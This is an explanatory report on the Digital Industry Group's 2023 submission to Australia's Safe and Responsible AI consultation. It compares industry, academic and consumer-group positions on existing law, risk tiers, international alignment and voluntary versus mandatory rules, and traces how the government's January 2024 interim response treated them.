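# DIGI's submission on Australia's 2023 Safe and Responsible AI discussion paper

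## DIGI and the government's 2023 consultation on AI

In mid-2023 the Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), an association of technology companies operating in Australia, made a submission in response to *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a discussion paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on how the country should govern artificial intelligence. DIGI argued that existing rules were enough to deal with AI and that rushing into new laws could hamper innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Tech industry calls for AI-friendly rules in Australia*, a short news report from August 2023. Officials still trace their policy back through the consultation. A ministerial brief released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) cites the undertaking that followed it, to "consider mandatory safeguards" for those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings.

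### Whom DIGI represented

DIGI is a non-profit association that lobbies for the digital industry. In a letter to the Treasury on 15 February, DIGI (2023) named nine founding members: Apple, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, TikTok, Twitter, Snap and Yahoo. Its managing director, Sunita Bose, signed the letter. Six months later, writing to the communications department on 18 August, DIGI (2023) gave the same list with Spotify added and Twitter under its new name, X. (Spotify became a "founding" member somewhere between the two letters, so DIGI evidently uses the word loosely.)

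DIGI's members do not all want the same things. DIGI told the Treasury that because its members differed in size and market status, it would comment on the consumer half of a competition regulator's report but not on the competition half. DIGI's positions are best read as ones its members could share, which may be less than any one of them would have asked for.

DIGI's membership has since changed. Writing to the Office of the Arts on 9 June, DIGI (2026) named thirteen members: Apple, Discord, eBay, Google, HelloFresh, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, Twitch and Yahoo. X and Linktree are missing, but DIGI introduced the list with "including", so they may still be members. Microsoft's arrival matters more here because it is a major developer and seller of AI, and the 2023 submission can't be taken to represent its views.

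### Voluntary codes and enforceable ones

DIGI also writes codes of conduct for its industry. The codes it has worked on have different consequences for companies that ignore them, which is relevant to any argument about voluntary rules.

The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation is voluntary. Disinformation is false content spread to deceive, and misinformation is false content spread without that intent. DIGI developed the code with eight large digital companies and launched it in February 2021, in response to a 2019 government policy statement. By August 2023, Apple, Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and X had adopted it, though Adobe, Microsoft and Redbubble were not on DIGI's list of members.

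Every signatory promises to publish and apply policies on false content, let users report it, take steps to reduce its spread, and publish a yearly report on these efforts. DIGI calls these core promises "mandatory", though signing is voluntary. Signatories can also opt into commitments on disinformation in paid content, bots and fake accounts, the sources of news and of political advertising, and work with researchers.

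In its August letter on a draft misinformation bill, DIGI supported legislation to strengthen oversight of the code by the media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). But it wanted limits on ACMA's power. DIGI said ACMA should request a new code only to deal with systemic failures by part of the industry, and only on disinformation. It also wanted ACMA to let a code run for at least 12 to 24 months before finding that it had failed.

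For the 2025 review of the voluntary code it runs, DIGI suggested removing misinformation from the code's scope and keeping only disinformation. One response, the *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, strongly opposed this change. By then Twitch had joined the signatories and X was no longer among them.

The online safety codes work differently. DIGI told the Treasury in February 2023 that it had co-led the development of proposed codes under the Online Safety Act 2021. Under that Act, industry bodies draft a code, and once the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registers it, companies in the relevant part of the industry must comply whether or not they helped write it. Mellis and Thomas (2023), in the second part of *An AI balancing act*, a guide from the law firm MinterEllison, call this kind of arrangement co-regulation, in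 which industry writes the code and legislation supplies the penalties. They add that pure self-regulation is often quicker to set up and easier to change.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* now lists the online safety codes, which it describes as "enforceable", among the ways the government addresses AI-related risks. DIGI's record is therefore decent evidence that industry can draft rules for itself, but much weaker evidence that companies will follow such rules without a regulator to enforce them, since the voluntary code does not apply to companies that never sign it or that leave it.

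### What the department asked about

The department published its 42-page discussion paper on 1 June 2023, alongside a report on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council. Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, said in *Safe and responsible AI*, the media release that launched both, that it was appropriate to consider whether Australia's existing safeguards were "fit for purpose". The government had already begun consulting on AI regulation in March 2022, according to the 2026 brief.

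The consultation's stated purpose was to find gaps in existing governance and ways to fill them. *Mind the Gap*, a summary by the law firm Cornwalls, notes that the department used "governance" to cover voluntary mechanisms as well as regulation. The department also defined AI broadly, from simple rule-following algorithms to neural networks, and included automated decision-making that may involve no AI. Any government action was meant to provide appropriate safeguards, especially for high-risk uses, and give businesses enough certainty to invest with confidence.

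The department connected these aims through public trust. Mellis and Thomas (2023) set out the reasoning in the first part of *An AI balancing act*: Australians had little confidence in AI, this had led to low adoption, and well-adapted regulation would help build the trust that adoption needed. DIGI's warning implies that hasty law could slow adoption instead. The disagreement is partly empirical, about whether fear of AI or fear of regulation was doing more to hold Australian businesses back. The department also described Australia as a "relatively small open economy" that would benefit from keeping its rules in harmony with those of other countries.

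Australia had no AI-specific statute, so the department surveyed the general law that already applied. Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023) lists this as privacy, consumer, competition, copyright, corporations, online safety, discrimination, administrative and criminal law, together with tort and contract. Sector-specific rules also covered therapeutic goods, food, motor vehicles, airline safety and financial services. Under the general law, for example, Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had breached Australian privacy law by scraping people's biometric data from the internet. The eSafety Commissioner could also have intimate images removed when someone shared them without consent, even if AI generated them.

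The government was already reviewing the Privacy Act, including how it should treat personal information in automated decisions, and preparing the misinformation bill that DIGI wrote about in August. Australia also had eight voluntary AI ethics principles, which the government had introduced in November 2019.

### Three ideas behind the dispute

**Risk-based regulation** sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause more harm, so the operator of a spam filter has to do little, while the operator of a surgical robot has to undergo an outside audit. **Technology-neutral law** governs conduct or outcomes regardless of the technology used. For example, a trader who misleads customers breaches consumer law whether a salesperson or a chatbot made the claim. **Ex-ante regulation** imposes duties before any harm occurs, such as a duty to test a system before release.

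The ideas overlap. An ex-ante duty can be risk-based if it applies only to dangerous uses, and some existing law is already ex-ante. The Therapeutic Goods Act, for example, controls which software a company may market as a medical device. Discrimination law mostly relies on complaints after the event, and job applicants can hardly complain about an algorithm if they do not know it rejected them. The claim that existing law is enough is therefore much easier to defend for some uses of AI than for others.

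In *Calculated risk*, a commentary on the discussion paper, the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth (2023) compared other governments' approaches. The United Kingdom proposed no AI-specific law and asked existing regulators to apply five principles, while China was writing rules for particular uses such as deepfakes. Corrs called the risk-based model a "Goldilocks" option between the two. That label somewhat understates the strictness of the European Union's version, which bans some uses of AI outright.

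### The draft risk tiers

The department attached a "possible draft" of a risk-based scheme modelled on the EU's. The table combines the accounts in King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), and Mellis and Thomas.

| Tier | Impact | Examples | Draft duties |
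|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, computer chess, shopping recommendations, chatbots that direct customers to services | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training, internal monitoring |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Credit checks on loan applicants, tools for hiring and evaluating staff, generative AI that assesses students or teachers, chatbots that direct people to emergency services | Comprehensive self-assessment, plain-language notices, points of human involvement, recurring training, frequent monitoring |
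| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | Impact assessment that outside experts review, published explanations, external audits |

Chatbots appear in two rows because the tier depends on the use rather than the technology. A chatbot that directs shoppers to the returns desk is low risk, and one that directs callers to an ambulance is medium risk. Sidley thought a similar chatbot could even be high risk in a medical setting if the existing process it followed discriminated against vulnerable people. The definitions rank uses by how severe and lasting their effects would be, regardless of how likely those effects are, so a rare catastrophe and a common one would be in the same tier.

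Some of the duties listed in the table would be harder to carry out than they appear. The department itself acknowledged that human sign-off could be too burdensome for systems that make decisions at great scale, where much of the value of automation lies. On explanations, Corrs Chambers Westgarth doubted whether true explainability was technically achievable for the more advanced systems.

General-purpose models fit the scheme worst. The developer of a large language model does not know whether a customer will use it to build a spam filter or a triage service, so the developer cannot say which tier applies. If every business that builds on the same model has to assess it again, they repeat work, and Corrs warned of duplicated and inconsistent compliance. The department recognised the difficulty and asked respondents how a risk-based approach might apply to such models.

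### Voluntary or mandatory

That was one of twenty questions. The department also asked which risks existing regulation missed, whether generic or technology-specific solutions worked better, and whether the government should ban any high-risk applications completely. Unlike the EU's proposal, the draft had no prohibited tier, so the department asked about bans separately, including how they would affect the technology sector and trade.

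Seven questions dealt with the risk-based approach. The department asked whether respondents supported it or had a better one, what its benefits and limits were, whether it suited some sectors or sizes of organisation more than others, and which elements it should contain. It also asked how to fit the approach into existing processes, such as privacy assessments, without duplication. In the last of the twenty questions, the department asked whether the approach should be "a voluntary or self-regulation tool" or a legal requirement, and whether it should apply to government or private bodies, to developers or deployers of AI, or to all of them.

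The effect of the three tiers in the table depends on whether they are voluntary or mandatory. Voluntary tiers would be a checklist that a careful company might follow anyway, while mandatory tiers would work much like licence conditions for the riskiest uses. A respondent could support "a risk-based approach" and mean either, so broad support for the phrase doesn't show which one respondents wanted. The department set out a range of measures from voluntary to regulatory, including technical standards, co-regulation, government guidance and supervised trial environments, known as sandboxes. Many of these could begin as guidance and become law later.

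### Timetable and response

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources at first allowed eight weeks for consultation, to 26 July 2023, but later extended the period. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published in January 2024, gives the final dates as 1 June to 4 August. The department received over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals. Virtual town halls had 345 attendees, and over 200 people took part in roundtables.

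The department had published 448 of the submissions by November 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, which reviewed a sample of them. Google, a DIGI member, also made its own submission, as did Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which DIGI had not named as members that year.

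## What DIGI argued and how others answered

The Digital Watch story, which was circulating by 28 August 2023, gives only DIGI's two headline claims, about existing rules and hasty legislation. The submission is missing from DIGI's site, and the consultation hub's page for *Supporting responsible AI*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' discussion paper, now shows only a closed survey. It is therefore unknown which laws DIGI had in mind, whether it supported risk tiers, how it wanted Australia's rules to fit with those of other countries, and whether it favoured voluntary measures.

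The Communications Alliance and the Tech Council of Australia, two other industry bodies, made their cases in more detail. The Communications Alliance represents telecommunications carriers, internet providers, platforms and equipment vendors. The Tech Council is the peak body for the technology sector, and its members include Google and Microsoft. Neither spoke for DIGI, but together their cases show the industry's reasoning.

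### Whether existing law was enough

In its submission of 26 July, the Communications Alliance (2023) said that technology-neutral law had so far regulated AI "quite capably". It wanted regulators to have the capacity to enforce that law against AI before new law was written. It argued that new AI rules would overlap with general and sector-specific ones, and that companies would face uncertainty wherever they differed. The Tech Council pointed to manufacturing, which is governed by general law, industry rules and standards rather than by one overarching statute. According to InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*, the council warned that a further layer of AI-specific rules, combined with tighter copyright, could drive investment offshore.

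Existing law had already been applied to some harmful uses of algorithms. In January 2020 the Federal Court found that the hotel-booking site Trivago had misled customers by saying it would help them find the cheapest rates. Its algorithm gave significant weight to the booking sites that paid Trivago the most per click. Customers overpaid by $38 million, and Trivago had to pay $44.7 million in penalties. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) cite the case in *Department of Industry, Science and Resources Discussion Paper*, their submission for the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney. They wanted far more reform than the industry bodies did, but agreed that technology-neutral law should be the default.

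Support for using existing law went beyond the technology industry. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a civil liberties group, also preferred enforcing technology-neutral law to rushing out new AI law. The Business Council of Australia told a New South Wales parliamentary committee that applicable laws largely already existed and the challenge was understanding their scope.

A law can apply to AI and still be inadequate. Davis and colleagues described several kinds of gap: no rule may exist, a regulator may lack the power to demand information about how a system works, a lawful use may still cause harm, or a penalty may be too small to deter large-scale harm. The Communications Alliance also wanted a gap analysis, covering much the same areas where the critics expected gaps. It would check whether the law divided responsibility sensibly between developers and deployers, whether it prevented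 or limited unlawful uses, and whether people affected by AI decisions could understand and contest them.

The two sides differed more over what to do in the meantime. The Alliance thought it premature to write a general AI statute or rush into new sector-specific law. HTI replied that the government already had many reform proposals, including the Privacy Act review and a 2021 Australian Human Rights Commission report on technology, and had not officially responded to most of them. The warning against haste is a weak argument against reforms that had already been through years of consultation, but a stronger one against a new AI statute, which would have to be drafted almost from scratch.

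The competition, communications, online safety and privacy regulators, which work together as the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), took a position between the two camps. In a joint submission, they supported considering how existing frameworks might be used or strengthened, according to a summary by the privacy regulator (OAIC, 2023). They also stressed that regulators needed to coordinate on AI because each has expertise the others need. The four agencies had a stake in the outcome, since they would have had to share responsibilities with any new AI regulator, but they knew better than most respondents what their own powers could achieve.

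Others wanted the government to go much further. In its *Submission to the DISR*, the consumer advocacy group CHOICE called for both economy-wide AI legislation and stronger sector-specific laws. The Australian Medical Association sought stronger national rules for AI in healthcare to protect patients' rights.

### DIGI's separate request on copyright

In a submission to the Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright enforcement review 2022-23*, a few months before the AI consultation, DIGI asked the government to change one existing law. Submissions to that review closed on 7 March 2023.

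DIGI said Australia's narrow copyright exceptions "would benefit from adjustment" so the country could take advantage of new technologies, InnovationAus reported. It gave the example of companies building AI to detect terrorist and child sexual abuse material. Such a system has to process a lot of legal as well as illegal material to learn the difference, and DIGI said it was unclear how far the existing exceptions allowed that. It recommended a flexible exception that would balance the interests of rights holders and users, because a series of narrow ones would be hard to keep up to date. In its own submission, Google asked the government to consider an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large datasets for patterns.

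The two submissions are compatible, since DIGI could believe both that the laws protecting people from AI were sufficient and that a law restricting AI development was too strict. But its argument that existing rules were enough clearly did not reflect a general preference for leaving the law unchanged.

### An illustration: a tool that screens job applicants

A hypothetical case shows what existing law can and can't do. An employer buys software that scores job applications and rejects the low scorers without giving reasons. Of 2,000 applicants, 800 are over 50. The software shortlists 240 of the 1,200 younger applicants (20%) but only 64 of the older ones (8%). At the younger group's rate, it would have shortlisted 160 older applicants, 96 more than it did.

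Australian discrimination law covers this kind of case in principle. An employer can break the law by using a selection method that looks neutral but disadvantages older people, unless the method is reasonable in the circumstances. A rejected applicant can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle complaints by conciliation, and can go to a federal court if that fails. But she has only a rejection email and can't see how other applicants fared. Only the employer or the vendor can compare 20% with 8%, and perhaps neither has done so. Even with those figures, she might lose if the employer showed that the tool measured something the job required.

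Privacy law would help her a little. If the Privacy Act covers the employer (most small businesses are exempt), she can ask to see the personal information it holds about her and have errors corrected. That might include her score, but not other applicants' scores, which she needs for the comparison. She could also complain if the tool had collected information about her improperly, but a tool can comply with every privacy rule and still be biased.

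The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) raised the same problem in general terms. According to HSF Kramer, the centre said that some harms from AI have no legal remedy and that interest groups needed more ways to enforce the law. In this case, a group able to demand the employer's figures could bring a complaint that no single applicant could support.

A duty to test beforehand would instead require the vendor to run the tool on past applications and compare shortlisting rates by age, sex and other protected characteristics. The vendor could also change only the graduation date on an application and see whether the score changed. If it couldn't justify a gap between groups, it would have to fix the tool before selling it. ADM+S's *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023) says one of the main benefits of a risk-based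 approach is that developers can prevent harm during design, so people don't have to wait for litigation.

But testing has drawbacks. The vendor needs to know applicants' age, ethnicity or disability, which is sensitive information that many employers avoid recording. Results for small groups are unreliable because, among 20 applicants, one extra person on the shortlist changes the rate by five percentage points. The vendor would have to test again after each major update, and an employer hiring for a different job might need its own check. A small business could hardly do all this, so most of the duty would have to fall on the vendor.

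HTI suggested keeping such costs in proportion with a framework for private companies similar to the one New South Wales already required its government agencies to follow. Agencies there assessed their smaller AI projects themselves, and an outside committee reviewed those worth over $5 million. A dollar threshold would work badly for companies, however, because a cheap screening tool can reject thousands of people.

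The Communications Alliance held that the law should not regulate something done with AI if it would allow the same thing done by hand. This principle counts against any special duty. A manager who skims résumés, for example, does not have to test her own judgement for bias. But her bias affects one workplace, while a vendor can sell software with the same flaw to hundreds of employers, and software is much easier to test than a manager. Parliament could also put the duty in discrimination law and apply it to any standardised selection method, including a paper test. This would be consistent with the Alliance's principle and would not need an AI statute. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a university research group, proposed reforms to discrimination and privacy law, among others, but did not propose this duty.

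### Risk-based rules

The two sides were closer on risk than on anything else. HSF Kramer found general support for a risk-based approach in its sample, including from Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. Google and HTI wanted regulators to weigh a harm's likelihood as well as its severity, which the department's draft tiers did not do. The Tech Council could accept a risk-based approach that focused on uses such as facial recognition and public-facing government services, provided it avoided blanket bans. CHOICE wanted the law to restrict high-risk uses and prohibit some of them.

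In its submission, *Discussion Paper* (2023), the insurance technology group Insurtech Australia objected that a central risk-based regime would be rigid and onerous and could stifle innovation. The Gradient Institute, a research body, doubted that the risk-based approach would deal effectively with context-specific risks.

For supporters, the harder problem was who would assign the ratings. The *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) by Reset.Tech Australia, a technology policy group, warned that companies rating their own products would have an incentive to rate them too low. It called for regulators or legislators to write the criteria and for outside review to extend below the top tier. ADM+S raised the same concern. This is a serious objection to the department's draft, which relied on self-assessment for everything except the highest-risk uses.

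Reset.Tech Australia also suggested that a model might count as high or unacceptable risk by default if its developer could not show either that it had consent to use the training data or that the use was fair and reasonable. That could cover many large language models, whose developers train them on text scraped from the web. It would also base the risk tiers on how a developer built a system rather than on the harm the system might do.

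Davis and colleagues wanted to define risk by its effect on rights the law already protects. On their test, an unwanted soft drink advertisement is a less severe risk than racial discrimination against someone applying for a home loan. This gives companies a more definite standard than "high impact". Their test also covers effects on Australia's liberal democratic system, which would be much harder for a company to assess.

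The Communications Alliance wanted any future tiers to depend on an AI system's purpose instead of the activity it performs. The same techniques can generate abusive images or find and remove them, so a rule based on the activity would cover both uses. Purpose is less useful for classifying general-purpose models because they have no single purpose.

### Fitting in with other countries

Business groups generally wanted Australia to follow international practice. The Australian Chamber's *Response to the 'Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia' discussion paper* stressed harmonisation with international frameworks where possible, to help the sector grow. Canva, the Australian design software company, wanted the government to use global definitions. The Communications Alliance went further and saw merit in Australia "refraining" from a leading role, so that it could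 learn from other countries' mistakes. It noted that EU lawmakers had already had to amend their draft AI Act to cover large language models, and took this as a sign that technology-focused law goes out of date quickly.

International alignment is a weak argument when other countries take different approaches. The Alliance pointed to the voluntary approaches of the United Kingdom and Singapore, though the UK expected to legally require its regulators to consider its principles if the need arose. Reset.Tech Australia also cited international practice, but to argue for binding rules. It noted that the EU had replaced its voluntary disinformation code with statutory obligations, and that by May 2023 the UK's prime minister was calling for "guardrails". It overstated the case in claiming that governments around the world were rejecting voluntary AI regulation, since the prime minister's change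 of tone had not changed UK law.

HTI's submission has the best account of what differing rules cost. Multinational companies save money by using one set of compliance measures everywhere, and some will stay out of markets that need special treatment. That supports the industry's fear of rules unique to Australia. But Australian companies selling AI products in the EU must follow some EU rules anyway, so similar duties at home would cost them less. (A business with no overseas customers would bear the full cost and gain no easier access to exports.)

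Davis and colleagues wanted Australians to have protection equivalent to that of EU citizens without copying the text or structure of the EU's Act. Laws that offer equal protection can still require different paperwork. Davis and colleagues saw international technical standards, which Australians were helping to write, as a way to align these requirements. Reformers didn't agree on a model, and UNSW Allens Hub preferred the Swiss approach to law reform over the EU's.

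### Voluntary or mandatory measures

The Communications Alliance recommended a voluntary or "light-touch" approach during what it called an early, transformational stage of AI. It argued that nobody yet knew exactly what they would be regulating, so early rules were likely to be wrong and would discourage investment. Voluntary rules are easier to change, but the Alliance did not say when the early stage would end or what evidence would justify binding rules sooner.

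Companies differed on how AI should be regulated. The Tech Council accepted that new "guardrails and regulations" were necessary. National Australia Bank supported targeted AI regulation where existing law left a material gap, and Atlassian, a software company, expected a mix of binding and non-binding measures. OpenAI encouraged voluntary commitments while governments worked out a framework, but it also recommended registration and licensing for future generations of foundation models, the large models that other products run on.

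Reset.Tech Australia opposed both voluntary codes and co-regulation, citing codes that DIGI had helped develop. The eSafety Commissioner had found the industry's draft online safety codes inadequate and sent them back. When the industry resubmitted them, she accepted six and rejected two, and her office began writing its own standards to replace the rejected codes. Telegram and BitChute, both known channels for disinformation, had not signed the voluntary disinformation code. In a December 2022 poll of 1,502 adults, only 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes.

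This evidence is stronger against voluntary codes than against co-regulation. In the online safety case, a regulator had the power to refuse weak drafts and used it, which is how co-regulation is supposed to work. Reset.Tech Australia argued more convincingly that the second round of drafting took up regulators', companies' and community groups' time while the harms continued, and that smaller companies had to rely on large international platforms to lead the process.

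HTI agreed that government and industry had relied too much on self-regulation, but it wanted to keep some voluntary measures alongside binding ones. Its proposed AI Act was fairly modest. It would define key terms, amend other laws, and let the minister make detailed rules for industry. Ministers can update such rules faster than Parliament can amend an Act, which partly answers the Alliance's fear that AI law would quickly go out of date. But companies would have to plan around rules that a minister could change.

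DIGI's warning about innovation applies most directly to binding rules. Reset.Tech Australia answered by citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which concluded that clear regulation lets companies take risks without worrying about legal exposure. Davis and colleagues conceded that badly drafted law can harm innovation, but argued that unclear law can also discourage responsible companies and encourage careless ones. They cited survey findings that only 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI systems and only 35% thought current safeguards adequate. These figures show a lack of confidence, but not that new laws would restore it or that more businesses would then adopt AI.

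The groups also disagreed about who should oversee AI. CHOICE wanted an AI commissioner with civil and criminal penalty powers, and a digital ombudsman to decide consumers' complaints. HTI also proposed an "AI Commissioner", but one that would advise government and existing regulators. (Two of the submission's three authors had been responsible for a similar recommendation at the Human Rights Commission in 2021.) HTI's proposal was close to those from industry. The Tech Council wanted a body of experts to help existing regulators interpret the law, and the Communications Alliance wanted an "AI capacity unit" with as much independence from the government as possible.

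## How the January 2024 interim response treated industry views

The Australian Government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. It rejected the claim that existing rules were enough, one of the two positions Digital Watch had attributed to DIGI. It did not announce a new law, but it was considering stronger guardrails for higher-risk AI. In the accompanying media release, *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic said the government had heard "loud and clear" that Australians wanted them.

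The government summarised the submissions with words such as "many" and "broadly" and did not say how many took each view. It said about 20% came from people writing in a personal capacity. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in three countries, counted 161 individuals (36%) and 106 firms. Bartlett's *AI regulation in Australia*, a review for the consultancy Deloitte, put individuals at over 25%. The differences may come from how each source classed academics and consultants who wrote under their own names. A statement that "submissions broadly agreed" is weak evidence of what companies wanted.

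### Existing law

The government reported that industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance from regulators, while consumer and academic groups more often wanted new laws or a dedicated AI Act like those under way in the EU, Canada and Korea. The industry view it described is milder than the one Digital Watch attributed to DIGI, since anyone who wants to amend a law presumably thinks it falls short. Bartlett found that OpenAI, Google and Meta favoured rules for each sector, arguing that AI systems differ so much between settings that regulators need deep knowledge of each one.

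The government accepted that many uses of AI need no regulatory response. But it concluded that existing laws do not adequately prevent AI harms before they occur, and that the response to harms afterwards needed more work too. Its reason was that AI acts at a speed and scale that make harms worse and sometimes irreversible. (In one passage the government said the laws "likely" fall short, and in its later list of conclusions it dropped the "likely".)

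Five months later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained the reasoning more fully in *Online Safety Act Review* (2024), a submission to another review. The department said that many Australian laws, including consumer law, mainly offer redress after harm. A fast system can harm many people before any regulator acts. The argument is much weaker for medical devices, which already need approval before sale. The government allowed for that by promising to use existing requirements in high-risk settings that already had mandatory guardrails.

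Submissions identified at least ten legislative frameworks that might need updating or clarifying. For example, it was unclear whether someone who makes a deepfake could be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct, and how developers could lawfully use creative work to train generative models. The list falls short of the gap analysis the Communications Alliance had requested because it collects the issues respondents raised rather than examining each law in turn.

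On reform, the government mostly pointed to work it had already started or planned:

- changes to privacy law
- an independent review of the Online Safety Act
- new powers for ACMA over misinformation
- stronger competition and consumer law for digital platforms
- research and consultation on AI and copyright
- a regulatory framework for automated vehicles

This was close to what industry groups had asked for. But amending an existing law can also create ex-ante duties. As part of the privacy reforms, the government had agreed in principle that private organisations should be required to assess the privacy impact of high-risk activities, as government bodies already did. A company that wanted no new duties before release would have gained little from having them in the Privacy Act instead of an AI Act.

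### Which uses count as high-risk

The government found a consensus for risk-based guardrails, but respondents disagreed about whether assessment should be voluntary and whether companies or outsiders should do it. The Gradient Institute and Reset.Tech Australia had raised doubts about context-specific risks and self-assessment. Respondents also objected that regulators might be unable to predict or quantify risks reliably, and that Australia had no regulator or legislation for such a scheme. The government listed these problems and left most of them for later.

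The interim response made a risk-based approach the first of its five guiding principles. The other four were to be proportionate, consult openly, work with international partners and put the community first. The response also promised that low-risk uses could "continue to flourish largely unimpeded". Respondents' examples included screening parcels and optimising a company's internal operations.

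How much this promise helps a company depends on which uses the government classes as high-risk. The discussion paper had put hiring tools in its middle tier. The EU's list of high-risk uses, described in the government's response, includes recruitment. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, the government suggested that its own definition would cover at least self-driving vehicles and tools that predict a person's suitability for a job or likelihood of reoffending. If the law firm read this correctly, hiring tools moved up a tier in seven months.

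The government also said it needed to consider specific obligations for frontier and general-purpose models. These would apply to the model itself, however customers used it, avoiding the difficulty of assigning a model with many uses to one tier. They would also subject some developers to Australian rules even if most of their customers' uses were harmless. Some respondents wanted bans on social scoring, behavioural manipulation and large-scale real-time facial recognition. The government recorded these suggestions but did not commit to any ban.

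### International interoperability

Bartlett found that technology companies strongly preferred parity with international rules, while finance, government and creative bodies also wanted Australian regulators to be consistent with one another. The government agreed that Australia had an interest in making its rules "interoperable with global processes".

The government's planned actions were mostly diplomatic. In November 2023 Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety, alongside the EU and 27 other countries. The government promised to meet its commitments under the declaration, including support for an international report on the science of frontier AI. It also wanted more Australian experts on the bodies that write technical standards, and to help shape global governance. The Communications Alliance had seen merit in Australia not taking a leading role. The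 government's plans were more active than that, though they mostly involved joining other countries' projects.

By January 2024, international alignment was also a weaker argument for light regulation than it had been when the consultation opened. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December. In October, the US president had issued an executive order requiring developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. Canada was introducing a voluntary code for generative AI but was also considering AI legislation. The Australian government did not say which of these approaches it should match most closely. HSF Kramer's *Australian Government announces mandatory regulation for high risk AI* (2024) cautioned that Australia's interests might differ from those of other major jurisdictions, such as in the balance between developers and users of AI.

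### Voluntary steps and possible duties

The finding least favourable to industry was that submissions broadly agreed companies' voluntary commitments were insufficient for AI systems capable of causing harm. The department put this more strongly in its June 2024 submission, which said the "overwhelming view from stakeholders" was that voluntary compliance was no longer enough for high-risk AI. Yet none of the government's immediate steps placed a duty on any company.

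| Measure | Status in January 2024 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Standard | The National AI Centre to develop it with industry | Voluntary |
| Labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material | The department to study the merits with industry | Voluntary |
| Temporary expert group | The department to set it up | Advisory only |
| Testing, transparency and accountability guardrails for high-risk AI | The government to consult on whether and how to introduce them | Mandatory if adopted, through existing laws or a new one |
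| Obligations for frontier and general-purpose models | The government to consider them | Undecided |

Businesses had told the government that they struggled to navigate the many sets of AI principles and needed principles turned into practical steps. In response, the safety standard would give them a single source of guidance.

The possible guardrails were much more demanding. Developers might have to test systems before and after release, sometimes with independent experts, and keep auditing them. They might also have to report publicly on a system's limitations and training data, make named staff responsible for safety, and train the people who build or deploy it. Labelling could become either voluntary or mandatory, since the government was studying a voluntary scheme but had also listed labels among the duties it might impose.

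The government's own wording leaves it unclear how firmly it had committed itself to guardrails. In one passage it said its immediate focus would be on "what" mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another on "whether" they were. The formal action was to consult on "the case for and the form of" guardrails, which supports the reading that the government had not yet decided to impose them. HSF Kramer's headline about mandatory regulation therefore went too far, and King & Wood Mallesons' conclusion that the government would seek to regulate probably did too. A later entry in the OECD's AI policy database, which lists the Department of Industry, Science and Resources as the responsible body, describes more work on options "rather than move immediately to legislative approaches".

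In practice, DIGI's reported warning against rushing fared better than its claim about existing rules. The government did not endorse the warning, but it decided to consult again, so companies faced no new AI law for the time being.

### Reactions

Both sides could welcome the response because so much was undecided. Kate Pounder, chief executive of the Tech Council, told the business news site SmartCompany that the council supported the risk-based approach and the voluntary standard. She thought it sensible to treat accounting software differently from a medical device or a car. She argued that experienced regulators already handled new technology well in medicine and vehicles, and that "letting them continue to do their jobs" was probably the best way to keep AI products safe. She also wanted industry experts in the advisory group and urged the government to go ahead with an AI investment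 plan it had said it would consider.

The Human Technology Institute (2024) called the response an important milestone because it believed the government had recognised that existing laws were inadequate. But it noted that the government had not yet outlined any substantive change to law or policy, and said it was vital to act now. It also repeated the main proposals from its 2023 submission.

The Australian Academy of Science's *Australian Government’s interim AI response a sensible first step* welcomed the government's promise to avoid disproportionate burdens, particularly on research and development. HSF Kramer thought that targeted duties for high-risk AI and softer measures for the rest struck "a good balance", but said the practical effect would be unclear until the government defined high risk.

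### Whether DIGI influenced the response

The main text of the interim response does not name DIGI. Its footnotes or tables might, but the plain-text copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, omits them. The government quoted UNICEF, Insurtech Australia, Professor Rocky Scopelliti and an anonymous respondent. It also based a diagram of AI's potential harms on the submission from the ADM+S research centre, as Campbell (2024) reported on the centre's website in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*.

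Being quoted in the interim response is poor evidence of influence. Insurtech Australia had objected to a central risk-based regime, but the government quoted it only on the value of guidance and public education about AI, and still adopted a risk-based approach. Likewise, an organisation that the government never mentioned could have had an effect.

Agreement between DIGI's views and the outcome would not show that DIGI caused it. The department had already published draft risk tiers and argued for harmony with other countries' rules before DIGI made its submission. Many other respondents also supported a risk-based approach, and HSF Kramer found that CSIRO, the national science agency, thought it well suited to unexpected events. ATSE, the technological sciences academy, said in *Safe and Responsible AI report welcome but action can start today* (2024) that the response included many of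 the issues and suggestions it had raised, such as expert testing of AI systems. Showing that DIGI made a difference would require evidence, such as drafts or records of meetings, that officials changed their plans after hearing from it.

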